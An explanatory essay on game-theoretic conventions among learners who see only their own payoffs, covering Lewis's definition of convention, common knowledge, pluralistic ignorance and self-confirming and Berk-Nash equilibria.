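# Shared conventions and false beliefs among learners that see only their own payoffs

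## Coordination games, conventions and what a player gets to see

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A coordination game is a game with more than one stable outcome in which the players do well by choosing actions that fit together. The standard example is traffic, where drivers who meet on a narrow road need to keep to the same side, and left works as well as right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a smaller example, in which two people want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and do not care which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant and 0 otherwise. A payoff measures how much a player values an outcome and need not represent money.

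*Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note arguing that a person can have conventions with their own later self, describes complementary games alongside matching ones. In a complementary game, the players must do different things to coordinate, as when one dancer steps forward and the other steps back. The players' interests may also differ slightly. If a phone call drops, one person should ring back while the other waits, but each would rather wait because the caller pays. In the encyclopedia's version, the caller gets 1 and the other person gets 2, and both get 0 if both ring or both wait.

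A set of choices, one for each player, is usually considered stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the payoff of a player who takes action *a* while the others take the combination of actions *b*. The choices form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player, *u*(*a*, *b*) is at least as large as *u*(*a′*, *b*) for any other action *a′* that player could take. If it is always strictly larger, the equilibrium is strict, and anyone who departs from it alone does worse. The dinner game has two strict equilibria, both at Luigi's and both at Fabio's. It has another in which each person tosses a coin and they meet half the time, but the equilibria that matter for conventions are mostly the pure ones, in which nobody randomises. The definition compares payoffs given what the other players actually do, regardless of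 what anyone believes.

People who repeatedly face the same coordination problem tend to settle on one way of solving it. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat, who must pull in time to move at all and do so without explicit agreement. The modern discussion starts from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), which treated such cases as coordination games. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* explains that Lewis's coordination problems have at least two suitable equilibria and players whose interests mostly coincide. Lewis's definition of a convention also includes conditions on what group members expect and know, and philosophers dispute whether those conditions belong there.

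Provisionally, a convention is a regularity in how a group solves a recurring coordination problem, where another regularity would also have worked. *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017), a simulation study, uses a similar definition and counts a convention as established once all the actors agree on one alternative. Both definitions concern behaviour and leave open whether people who follow a convention must also have true beliefs about it.

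### Two games for three players

Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* describes a laboratory game in which three people each choose a red or a blue button on a computer screen, without being able to communicate. If all three choose the same colour, each earns 10 tokens. The same three people play ten rounds, with feedback after each. At least two players always choose the same colour, so after a failed round the third knows which colour to switch to. Of 141 participants, 93 chose red in the first round. Guala connects this with the red button's position on the left of the screen, where people tend to look first. Groups that had coordinated once nearly always kept coordinating.

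Guala's participants earn tokens only when all three match, so anyone who earns them can work out what the other two did. With a small change to the payoff rule, a player can earn a payoff without being able to tell what both of the others did. In the majority game, each of three players picks L or R and earns 1 if at least one other player picked the same, otherwise 0. In the threshold hunt, each of three players picks Stag or Hare. Hare always pays 1, while Stag pays 3 if at least two players pick it, including the player itself, and otherwise 0. The hunt adapts Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a stag hunt that succeeds only if every hunter joins, but it requires only two of the three players.

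A player's payoff in either game depends on its own choice and on how many of the other two pick L, or Stag:

| Game and own choice | Neither of the others picks L / Stag | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority game, L | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority game, R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold hunt, Stag | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold hunt, Hare | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The majority game has two pure equilibria, all three on L and all three on R. Everyone then earns 1, and a player who switches alone drops to 0. The other six combinations are two-against-one splits. None is an equilibrium, because the odd one out earns 0 and could earn 1 by joining the pair. The pair already earns 1 in a split, so earning 1 is a poor sign that the whole group has coordinated. If three players choose by tossing coins, on average they will be unanimous in one round out of four, but each will earn 1 in three rounds out of four.

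The threshold hunt also has two pure equilibria. When everyone plays Stag, each player earns 3, and a player who switches to Hare earns 1. When everyone plays Hare, each earns 1, and a player who switches to Stag earns 0. Groups split between Stag and Hare are not in equilibrium. If two players hunt stag, the third would earn 3 instead of 1 by joining them, and a lone stag hunter would do better by switching to Hare. All the pure equilibria in both games are strict. The two in the majority game are equally good, but in the hunt all-Stag gives every player three times the payoff of all-Hare.

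The provisional definition counts any of the four equilibria, including all-Hare, as a convention if a group keeps to it, though one could object to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seumas Miller argues that hunting hares cannot be a convention on Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter has no preference that the others hunt hares too. A related difficulty arises in the majority game, where two players who match earn 1 whatever the third does and so have no stake in whether the third conforms.

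### What a player learns after a round

What a player can learn from experience depends on what the player observes, which a list of actions and payoffs does not specify. In their textbook *Game Theory*, Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025) add a feedback function *f* for each player, which assigns to every combination of actions the message that the player receives at the end of the round. A player who took action *a* and received message *m* can infer from this message only that the others took one of the combinations *b* for which *f*(*a*, *b*) = *m*.

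*Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria*, a set of lecture slides (Battigalli, 2025), includes two special cases at opposite ends of a range. With perfect feedback, the message is the full list of players' actions. With payoff-only feedback, *f* = *u*, so the message is the player's own payoff. The player sees only that payoff after each round, though it also remembers its own action. In the majority game, a player who knows the rules, picks L and earns 1 can infer that at least one of the other two picked L. If it earns 0, it can infer that both picked R.

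A player can infer more from its payoffs if it remembers its own actions. A majority-game player who earned 1 but forgot which button it had pressed could not rule out any combination of the others' actions. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of information feedback and selfconfirming equilibrium*, give an example in which a player randomises evenly between two actions and wins half the time. The player can work out its opponent's whole plan if it tracks which action brought which payoff, but many plans fit if it knows only its overall success rate.

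Markets provide intermediate cases. In an example from Battigalli's lecture, three firms each bring 0, 1 or 2 units of a good to market, the price is 6 minus the total, and each unit costs 2 to make. A firm that sells 1 unit and sees a price of 3 can infer that its two rivals sold 2 units between them, though not who sold what. If the firm sees only its profit, it can still infer this after selling 1 unit, because a profit of 1 means the price was 3. But if it produced nothing, its profit is 0 whatever its rivals did, and it learns nothing about them. Under payoff-only feedback, then, a player's own choice affects how much it can find out. The hare hunter likewise learns nothing about others' choices, because it earns 1 in every case.

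A player may not observe even its own payoff. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of people who care about other people's incomes but observe only their own. Because payoffs in game theory measure everything a player cares about, these people never learn their exact payoffs. Payoff-only feedback excludes such cases by assuming that players observe their own payoffs.

### Hidden actions, unknown rules, unknown players

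With payoff-only feedback, a player sees only its own payoffs. Studies of learning in games differ on whether the player also knows how actions determine payoffs, and on whether it knows that other players exist.

A player can know the rules of a game without seeing the others' actions. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that each player knows its own payoff function and its own feedback function. The inferences above depend on that knowledge. A player who doesn't know the rule of the majority game cannot conclude from a payoff of 1 that another player picked the same letter.

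A player may also be able to observe another player's actions without knowing their own payoff function. In an example in Battigalli and colleagues' textbook, two people work on a joint project. If they put in efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂, the output is *K* · *a*₁^θ₁ · *a*₂^θ₂, where *K* is a constant and each θ measures how productive a partner is. Each partner's payoff is the output minus the square of their own effort. A partner who does not know *K*, or the other's θ, does not know their own payoff function, even if they can observe the other's effort. They know how they value output and effort, but not how much output a given pair of efforts will produce. The textbook therefore treats knowledge of one's own payoff function as a substantive assumption, which experimenters usually satisfy by explaining the rules but which often fails in economic life.

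Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, goes further and considers people who know neither what game they are in nor who the other players are. Commuters, for example, choose routes that affect one another's travel times without knowing one another's plans or how those plans affect their own journeys. Traders in a financial market probably do not know everyone who is trading. The extreme case is a learner that does not know other players exist. It has no beliefs about what they do, and so no false ones, but it may well be wrong about its surroundings. It may believe that pressing L gives a payoff of 1 regardless of what anyone else does, when it does so only because another player keeps pressing L.

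These differences limit how far a finding from one setting applies to another. Guala's participants knew the whole game, and knew that the others knew it. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, assume that players know their own payoff functions but have to learn the others' strategies and the probabilities of chance events, and treat beliefs about the two separately. Zschache's simulated actors know neither the payoff structure nor anyone else's choices. Learning rules that use only a player's own past actions and payoffs are called "completely uncoupled", whereas Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, uses "uncoupled" for rules whose users know their own payoff function and can observe what the others do.

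### Settled play and false belief

A player's conjecture is its belief about what the other players do, expressed as a probability distribution over their combinations of actions. A rational player, in the textbook's sense, takes an action with the highest expected payoff given its conjecture. In the majority game, L fails only if both others pick R, and R fails only if both pick L, so a rational player picks L whenever it thinks two Ls are more likely than two Rs. In the threshold hunt, Stag is the better choice when the player thinks the chance that at least one other hunts stag is above one third, since a one-third chance of 3 has the same expected payoff as a certain 1. Both conditions are easy to meet, so players with quite different conjectures can take the same action.

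Suppose that three players play one of these games repeatedly with payoff-only feedback, and that from some round on each of them keeps to one action. Can a player's belief about the others, or about the game, stay false? If everyone saw every action, beliefs about the others' actions could not stay false, because, as Battigalli and colleagues note, observation then confirms a conjecture only if it is correct. But a player could still be wrong about the payoff from an action that nobody has tried.

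When the three players split in the majority game, one earns 0 and has a reason to try something else, whether or not a mistaken belief led to its choice. The puzzling case is when all three pick L and earn the 1 they expected, but one of them is sure that one of its partners picks R.

That player also differs from one who merely has doubts. A player who thinks the third member of the group is equally likely to pick L or R is not certain of anything false. By a strict standard, a conjecture about settled play is false only if it gives probability zero to what the others actually do. Game theorists often use the term more loosely. In his lecture, Battigalli describes a player as having an "incorrect belief" when she is merely sufficiently afraid of an action that her opponent never takes. The strict standard suits the question better, because we would expect doubt to persist when the evidence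 is thin.

The probabilities a player assigns to its next partner's actions do not always show whether the player is uncertain or mistaken, though. In one of the textbook's examples, players meet partners drawn from a large population, a quarter of whom take a certain action, but some players put the chance of meeting such a partner at one half. A player may give this estimate because it has no idea how common the action is, or because it falsely believes that exactly half the population takes it. To distinguish the two, one must also know what the player believes about the population.

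## Does a convention require true beliefs?

Suppose again that three players of the majority game have settled on L, but one of them is wrongly sure that a partner picks R. Whether the group has a convention depends on what the definition of a convention requires of its members. David Lewis's definition requires a lot, and most later definitions drop or replace some of his conditions.

### Lewis's five clauses

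Lewis began with a rough definition. A regularity R in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, everyone expects everyone else to follow it, and everyone prefers to follow it if the others do, because they face a coordination problem that R solves. His final definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, has five clauses:

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects all the others to follow R.
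3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. As long as no more than one person departs from R, everyone would rather that all followed it.
5. Some other regularity, R′, is incompatible with R, and everyone would rather that all followed R′ if no more than one person departed from that.

Lewis also requires that the five clauses be true and that their truth be common knowledge in the group. Roughly, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. He later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

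Clause 4 requires more than Nash equilibrium, because each player must also want the others not to deviate. Guala's button game meets this condition, because if one player deviates, all three lose their tokens. The majority game fails it on a strict reading, because two players who match are unaffected by what the third does. The threshold hunt also fails it, because two stag hunters do just as well without the third.

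The rough definition has no such clause, and when Lewis applied it to Rousseau's hunters, he concluded that catching rabbits separately was also a convention. Seumas Miller's objection about hares therefore applies only to the final definition. To separate this difficulty from the question of belief, we can read clause 4 more weakly, as requiring only that nobody would prefer a departure from R. All the pure equilibria of both games then satisfy the clause, and only the players' beliefs remain in doubt.

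### Common reason to believe

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. He analysed it in terms of what people have reason to believe, given their evidence and the ways of reasoning they accept. People can have reason to believe something without knowing it or even having thought about it, so some philosophers prefer the term "common reason to believe".

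A state of affairs *A* indicates a proposition *x* to someone if having reason to believe that *A* holds gives that person reason to believe *x*. The members of a group have common reason to believe *x* if some *A* holds such that (1) everyone has reason to believe that *A* holds, (2) *A* indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that *A* holds, and (3) *A* indicates *x* to everyone.

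In Lewis's example, two people are talking when one has to leave early, and she says she will come back to the same place tomorrow. Call this event A and her return *x*. Both people were there, so each has reason to believe that A happened and that the other has reason to believe it too. A also gives the man who stays behind reason to expect *x*. If he assumes that she draws the same conclusions from A as he does, he has reason to think that she also has reason to expect *x*. He can repeat this step to conclude that she has reason to think the same of him, and so on.

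The argument depends on the assumption that other people reason alike, which Lewis also uses to explain how conventions last. In Oberlin, Ohio, where local phone calls used to cut off after three minutes, residents had a convention that the original caller rang back. A resident's past experience fits both the rule "the caller rings back" and the rule "the caller rings back until today, and waits from tomorrow". As *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* explains, Lewis thought people follow precedent successfully because they mostly find the same patterns natural.

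None of this guarantees that *x* is true. The woman may fully intend to return and then miss her train. Lewis later called "common knowledge" an unfortunate term because what it covered might not be knowledge, or even true.

Lewis's definition requires the five clauses to be true as well as commonly believed. If everyone follows the regularity R, anyone who expects everyone to follow it is right. False beliefs can coexist with a Lewis convention only if they are about something outside the clauses, such as how the convention began. In one of Lewis's examples, four campers agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them, but each still searches in his usual direction because he expects the others to search in theirs. The newcomer could believe any story about how the arrangement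 began, and it would still be a convention.

### What fails when players see only payoffs

Suppose the three majority-game players know the rules, have payoff-only feedback and have all picked L for fifty rounds. Clause 1 holds. Clause 2 is in doubt, because a player who gets a payoff of 1 cannot tell whether both partners picked L. Their shared history also cannot be the basis for common reason to believe, since each player would have seen the same fifty payoffs if one partner had picked R every time.

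Lewis does not require people to have witnessed the same events. He points out that two American drivers can each infer that everyone drives on the right even if they have never seen any of the same cars. But both drivers have seen other cars, while learners that see only their own payoffs cannot observe others' actions directly.

Players who know the rules have other ways to satisfy clause 2. They may have agreed on L before the first round, or L may stand out for all of them, as the red button on the left seems to have done for Guala's participants. They can also reason that a partner who kept picking R against two Ls would have earned 0 each time and would probably have tried L by now. A player who assumes that its partners notice and respond to their payoffs has some reason to expect unanimity, despite never having observed it. So payoff-only feedback does not by itself rule out a convention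 in Lewis's sense.

Players who don't know the rules are in a worse position, because they can draw neither inference. Their payoffs may still have the pattern that clauses 3 to 5 describe, but the players have no reason to believe this, so the common knowledge condition fails. A learner that doesn't know other players exist also fails clause 2, because it has no expectations about them. For a group of such learners, only clause 1 clearly holds. Lewis says that a child may conform to a convention of language "without reason", and is then not party to it. A learner that repeats L because L has brought good payoffs has a reason, but that reason doesn't involve anyone else.

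### Definitions that ask for less

Several philosophers and economists have proposed definitions that weaken the conditions on belief or drop them. Vanderschraaf's *Convention as correlated equilibrium* (1995) keeps Lewis's idea that a convention rests on matching expectations, but replaces his kind of equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players may base their actions on a signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and nobody can gain by ignoring it.

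Skyrms (2023), in *Quasi-Conventions*, uses a version of the game Chicken in which each of two players either gives way or is aggressive. Both earn 6 if both give way. If only one does, that player earns 2 and the aggressor earns 7, and if neither does, both earn 0. A device selects one of three outcomes with equal probability: both give way, only the first does, or only the second does. It tells each player only what that player should do. A player told to give way can expect the other to do either with equal probability, so giving way is worth 4 on average and aggression 3.5. A player told to be aggressive knows that the other will give way, so aggression earns 7 and giving way would earn 6. Both therefore do best to follow the device, and each earns 5 on average. This explanation of why they comply assumes that they know the device's probabilities, and so have true beliefs about them.

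Vanderschraaf adds a public intentions criterion, which requires that each person want their intended action to be common knowledge. This is weaker than Lewis's condition in one way, because people can want something to be common knowledge even when it isn't. A majority-game player would be glad for its partners to know that it will pick L, but a learner unaware of its partners cannot want this.

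Skyrms also considers a further generalisation, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to commit to a device before they learn which action it assigns them. Suppose Xena and Yvette contribute *x* and *y* to a shared project. Xena's payoff is *x* + 4*y* − (*x* + *y*)², and Yvette's is *y* + 4*x* − (*x* + *y*)². They toss a coin to decide who contributes 1 and who contributes nothing. The contributor gets 0 and the other gets 3, so before the toss each expects 1.5, and neither can expect more by refusing to take part. But once Xena has lost the toss, she would do better to contribute only 0.5, which would give her 0.25.

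Skyrms calls such arrangements quasi-conventions. They can give everyone a higher payoff than any correlated equilibrium, but the losers are tempted to back out. Skyrms concludes that quasi-conventions are too unstable to count as conventions unless some larger arrangement holds people to their commitments. The little experimental evidence available supports this. In an experiment by Georgalos and colleagues that Skyrms describes, most participants declined to commit to a device of this kind and instead played the game's ordinary Nash equilibrium, even though its payoff was lower.

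A false belief could also keep people following a quasi-convention. If Xena wrongly thought that cutting her contribution would leave her with less than nothing, she would contribute in full and the arrangement would survive. Skyrms's test for stability uses the real payoffs, so it would still class the arrangement as unstable.

Other critics accept Lewis's view that a convention is an equilibrium but object to his requirement of common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the economist Ken Binmore as one of them. In the game theorist Robert Aumann's formal theory, people gain common knowledge through public events, which cannot happen without everybody knowing about them. Large societies have many conventions but few such events.

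A defender of common knowledge could reply with Ariel Rubinstein's Email Game, in which two players' computers automatically confirm each message, then each confirmation, until a message gets lost. However many messages arrive, the players never reach common knowledge, and Rubinstein showed that rational players would then never risk the better joint action. Binmore answers that this result comes from an unnecessary simplifying assumption in the game. The Email Game also concerns ideally rational players facing a risky choice for the first time, whereas people who have driven on the right for years can rely on that experience.

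Evolutionary accounts explain conventions without beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sugden defines a convention as a system of evolutionarily stable strategies. Roughly, this means that once most people follow it, different behaviour by a few people won't spread. A common model is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads at a rate that depends on how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average. The model fits animals that inherit their behaviour. Young and others doubt that it fits people, who generally act on beliefs and desires, though theorists have tried to derive the same pattern from imitation and reinforcement.

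Cailin O'Connor's current view is close to these accounts. In *Convention for One*, O'Connor counts common knowledge among the "bells and whistles" of Lewis's definition and takes its core to be arbitrary solutions to coordination problems. O'Connor also thinks convention is a vague category with clear and borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, O'Connor proposed in earlier work to measure how arbitrary an outcome is by how likely it was to emerge. On that measure, nearly everything counts as conventional to some degree.

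Some alternatives to Lewis's account also seem to exclude learners who see only payoffs, including two that *Convention for One* compares. Ruth Millikan defines conventions as patterns that people reproduce because of precedent and not because the pattern works better. Her definition doesn't require common knowledge, but it would seem to exclude a learner that sticks with L because of its payoffs. Margaret Gilbert defines a convention as a principle that a group has jointly accepted, which players can't do if they don't know they are in a group.

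### Different views of the same situation

Lewis's account of common reason to believe assumes that everyone perceives the basis A correctly and in the same way. The frame model, a later extension of his theory, drops this assumption. A frame is the set of concepts a person uses to represent a situation. Two people with different frames can see the same events and understand them differently, and each can misjudge how the other understands them.

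Let A be the actual state of affairs, as an observer who knew everything would describe it. Let *V*ᵢ be person *i*'s view of A, and let *V*ᵢⱼ be what *i* takes person *j*'s view to be. The model replaces Lewis's conditions with these:

- Each person *i* has reason to believe *V*ᵢ.
- *V*ᵢ indicates *x* to *i*.
- *V*ᵢ indicates to *i* that every other person *j* has reason to believe *V*ᵢⱼ.
- If *V*ᵢ indicates some conclusion to *i*, then *i* has reason to believe that *V*ᵢⱼ indicates the same conclusion to *j*.

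The last condition needs to hold only for the conclusions that the argument uses. The first two conditions give *i* reason to believe *x*. The third gives *i* reason to believe that *j* has reason to believe *V*ᵢⱼ, and the fourth gives *i* reason to believe that this view leads *j* to *x*. So *i* has reason to believe that *j* has reason to believe *x*. Repeating the argument gives reasons to believe *x* at every higher level, as in Lewis's theory. Lewis's version is the special case in which *V*ᵢ, *V*ᵢⱼ and A are the same.

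These conditions don't require *V*ᵢ to be an accurate view of A, or *V*ᵢⱼ to match what *j* thinks. People need only arrive at the same *x* and believe that the others will too. If *x* is "we will all carry on as before" and everybody does, their expectation comes true and they see no sign that the views behind it are wrong.

Juvenile gangs are an example. In the 1960s, the sociologist David Matza wrote about gang members who often revealed deep unease about their gang's behaviour in private interviews, but didn't voice it in front of one another. Each thought that the others admired violence, and joined in partly to keep their respect. Some members did take pride in it. But because everyone joined in, everyone appeared committed, which gave the reluctant members further evidence that they were alone in their doubts. Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for situations in which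 many members of a group privately reject a practice but believe that most of the others accept it.

In the frame model, a reluctant member thinks the violence is wrong but that he had better take part. He assumes that another member thinks violence earns respect and deserves it. Either view implies that everyone will join in next time, and everyone does. The reluctant member correctly predicts what the others will do but is wrong about why. Relations between Britain and its American colonies before the 1760s may have been similar, with each side misreading why the other cooperated.

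The gang members can see far more than players with payoff-only feedback can. They watch each other act, but they can't see what the others think about it. Observing everyone's actions would correct the majority-game player who wrongly believes that a partner picks R, but it makes the gang members' mistake more convincing to them.

The model shows that false views can support consistent expectations, but not how often they do, and it does not explain how people revise their frames over time. It also hardly applies to a learner that does not know other players exist, because the third condition requires each person to have a view about the others, and a person cannot hold beliefs about something missing from their frame.

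### Five errors about a convention

People who follow a convention can be wrong about it in at least five ways. They can be wrong about what the others do. For example, a player may be sure that a partner picks R when the partner does not. They can be wrong about what determines their payoff, as when a learner wrongly thinks L pays 1 whatever anyone else does. They can be wrong about what would happen if someone deviated. A gang member may expect a beating if he stays at home, when nobody would touch him. They can also be wrong about why the others conform, or about whether there is any alternative.

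The table shows whether a group can still have a convention, by each definition, when its members make one of these errors:

| Error about | Lewis's final definition | Vanderschraaf | Frame model | Evolutionary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the others do | No | No | No | Yes |
| What determines one's payoff | No | Only if they still take the others into account | Only if they still take the others into account | Yes |
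| What would follow a deviation | Yes, if deviating really would be worse | Yes, if deviating really would be worse | Yes | Yes, if deviating really would be worse |
| Why the others conform | Only if they are right about the others' preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether an alternative exists | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under every definition that mentions belief, the group in the first row has no convention, no matter how long all three players keep picking L. One player is sure that a partner picks R, so it does not expect everyone to conform. The regularity is a convention only under definitions based on behaviour and payoffs, such as those in the evolutionary accounts.

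The row on deviation depends on how one reads "prefers" in Lewis's definition. Most members of a gang may join in only because they fear a punishment that would never come. They prefer to take part given what they believe, though each would be better off staying home. If "prefers" refers to the payoffs people would actually get, the gang's behaviour isn't an equilibrium. Game theorists have a separate concept, self-confirming equilibrium, for choices that are best given beliefs that experience never contradicts.

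Errors about why others conform are a bigger problem for Lewis than they first appear. Clauses 3 and 4 concern people's preferences, and the group must have common reason to believe that both clauses hold. Gang members who think the others love violence for its own sake are wrong about those preferences. The reluctant ones may also wish the others would stop, which violates clause 4 even on the weaker reading. Lewis discusses a similar case, in which people dress like the majority but hope that a few others will dress differently so that they can sneer at them. Everyone dresses alike, and nobody wants to change their own clothes, but Lewis denies that this is a convention. By his standards, the gang's violence probably isn't one either, so the example counts against him only if we already think it is one.

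### Burge's villagers and Lewis's defence

Tyler Burge raised the best-known objection about alternatives in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, he imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members wrongly believe, on religious grounds, that no other language is possible. Their use of the language looks as conventional as anyone else's, but it doesn't meet Lewis's final definition because they have no common reason to believe clause 5.

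Burge agreed with Lewis that a convention must have an alternative, but denied that the people who follow it must know this. In his view, a language is conventional because it arose through historical accident, not through some law of biology, psychology or society, and because its speakers could, with about the same effort, have learned a different language that served much the same purpose.

A defender of Lewis might answer that common reason to believe does not require actual belief. Perhaps the villagers have evidence that other languages are possible, such as children who invent words, but fail to draw the conclusion. But what people have reason to believe depends partly on the reasoning they accept, and the villagers' religion may teach them to explain such evidence away. The blog post *Language Use Without Conventions* argues that the objection applies even to Lewis's weakest versions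 of the knowledge condition. If enough French speakers thought that French was innate, or even just thought that enough other speakers believed this, they would have no convention of using it.

Lewis could also reply that his concept need not match ordinary usage. He tells readers who disagree about the sneering dressers, "I did not undertake to analyze anyone's concept of convention but mine." That is fair, but it leaves open why anyone should adopt his concept instead of a simpler one.

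Lewis's explanation of how conventions last gives a better answer. People expect others to conform because they have conformed before, and this expectation gives them a reason to conform themselves. People who conform for this reason can also change together. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, drivers changed sides on the appointed day because each expected the others to. Drivers who had merely learned that the left side was safe, without knowing that this depended on other drivers, would have had no reason to move. Similarly, majority-game players who understand that L is rewarded because most players choose it could all switch to R after an announcement, while learners who think L is rewarded whatever others do would ignore it. The two groups behave identically until something changes, which is a good reason to keep Lewis's condition on expectations,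 or at least to say when a group fails to meet it.

This defence does not extend to what people must know about alternatives. Burge's villagers use their words because their neighbours do, and if the neighbours began to use a new word for bread, the villagers would pick it up. Their expectations of one another are enough for Lewis's explanation, which does not depend on their mistaken belief that no other language is possible. The definition would therefore lose little if it no longer required common knowledge of clause 5.

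## Beliefs that experience never contradicts

The gang member who wrongly expects a beating if he stays at home will never find out he is mistaken. Suppose that joining in is worth 1 to him, and that staying at home is worth 3 if the others leave him alone and 0 if they beat him. In fact they would always leave him alone. If he puts the chance of a beating above two thirds, he expects less than 1 from staying at home. He therefore joins in, gets the 1 he expected, and sees nothing that contradicts his belief, which makes this a self-confirming equilibrium.

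### What the definition requires

The formal definition uses the feedback function *f*, which gives the message a player receives after each combination of actions. Suppose a player has settled on action *a*. Let *p* be the true probability distribution over the others' combinations of actions *b*, and let *q* be the player's conjecture about them. The players are in a self-confirming equilibrium if two conditions hold for each of them:

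1. The action is a best reply to the conjecture. For every other action *a′*, Σ *q*(*b*)*u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *q*(*b*)*u*(*a′*, *b*), where the sums run over all *b*.
2. Feedback confirms the conjecture. For every message *m*, *q* and *p* give the same total probability to the combinations *b* for which *f*(*a*, *b*) = *m*.

In the gang example, *b* is what the others would do if the member stayed away. When he joins in, he gets 1 whatever *b* is, so every conjecture about *b* predicts his feedback exactly.

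Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because each action is a best reply to what the others actually do, so each player can hold the true conjecture, *q* = *p*, which fits any feedback. But some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria. The gang member's joining in, for example, is not part of a Nash equilibrium, because the others would leave him alone if he stayed home, and he would be better off there.

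Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) prove in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* that if a player observes its own payoff, any belief that its observations confirm gives the true expected payoff of the action it is using. A mistaken belief can therefore change the player's choice only by making some untried action look worse than it is.

Coarser feedback can leave more false beliefs uncorrected. Suppose that, whatever a player does, it can infer from detailed feedback everything it could infer from coarse feedback. Any conjecture that fits the detailed feedback then also fits the coarse feedback, so every equilibrium that is self-confirming under detailed feedback is also self-confirming under coarse feedback. In the ETH Zurich master's thesis *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) proves that this remains true for players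 who distrust their own models of the game.

If players see every action, only true conjectures survive, and the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. If the feedback never varies, any action that is a best reply to some conjecture can persist. When players see only their own payoffs, the outcome can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on the game. Battigalli and colleagues show that every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if players observe their payoffs and what a player can infer about the others does not depend on its own action.

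The dinner game has both properties. Someone who goes to Luigi's and gets 0 knows the other person went to Fabio's, and would have learned just as much by going to Fabio's. Two people who know the rules of that game therefore cannot stay wrong about each other, even if they see only their own payoffs. The majority game lacks the second property, and so does the gang member's situation, because he can learn how the others treat absentees only by being absent.

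### From Hayek to reinforcement learning

In a 1937 passage that Formenti quotes, the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that an equilibrium may exist "only because some people have no chance of learning about facts" that would change their plans. Pierpaolo Battigalli formalized this idea in game theory in 1987 as conjectural equilibrium. His version allowed any feedback that included a player's own payoff, but required everyone in the same role to hold the same belief.

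Drew Fudenberg and David Levine independently introduced the term "self-confirming equilibrium" in 1993. They studied games in which people move in turn and see how each game ends, but not what their opponents would have done at points the game never reaches. Economists now often use their term for both concepts.

Also in 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who plan over a whole repeated game and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In their subjective equilibrium, each player's plan is best given its beliefs about how its surroundings will respond. Those beliefs correctly predict what the player will observe if it follows the plan, but may be wrong about what would happen if it did something else.

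Kalai and Lehrer also showed that learning leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium if players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they initially give positive probability to what the others will really do. Such players eventually predict one another well, and nobody could then gain more than a small amount ε by changing plans.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this work to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. In each round the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Payoff-only feedback is the special case in which the observation is empty.

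The analysis starts from a classic theorem about Bayesian prediction. If the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, then with probability one the total variation distance between its predictions and the true probabilities of future events shrinks to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any single event. But the theorem covers only events that follow from the agent's own way of acting, so an agent that never picks action R can come to predict its whole future correctly and still be wrong about R.

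Meulemans and colleagues then let agents predict their own actions as well. Such an "embedded" agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with those of others. Their main result on learning is that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an ε-version of this equilibrium. The agents reach an equilibrium based on the true similarities between them only under further conditions.

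Learners that see only their own payoffs could make a new kind of mistake about a convention. Suppose two agents always pick L, and each believes that whenever it switched to R, the other would too. They have never tested this belief, because neither has ever switched.

A grain of truth is also hard to guarantee. Suppose agent 1's best plan is missing from the possibilities that agent 2 considers. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and perhaps agent 2's best plan, which may then be missing from the possibilities that agent 1 considers, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with a prior that covers every computable universe, but this construction is for idealised agents and is not a practical learning algorithm.

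### When no available model is true

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) studied agents that each consider a fixed set of models, which may not include the true one. In what they call a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses the best action given its beliefs, and believes only in the models in its set that come closest to predicting its feedback.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model's predictions are from the true probabilities. If *P*(*m*) is the true probability of feedback message *m* and *Q*(*m*) is the probability that a model gives it, the divergence is Σ *P*(*m*) log(*P*(*m*)/*Q*(*m*)). It is zero if the model gives every message its true probability and positive otherwise. An agent that uses several actions weights the divergence for each by how often it takes that action.

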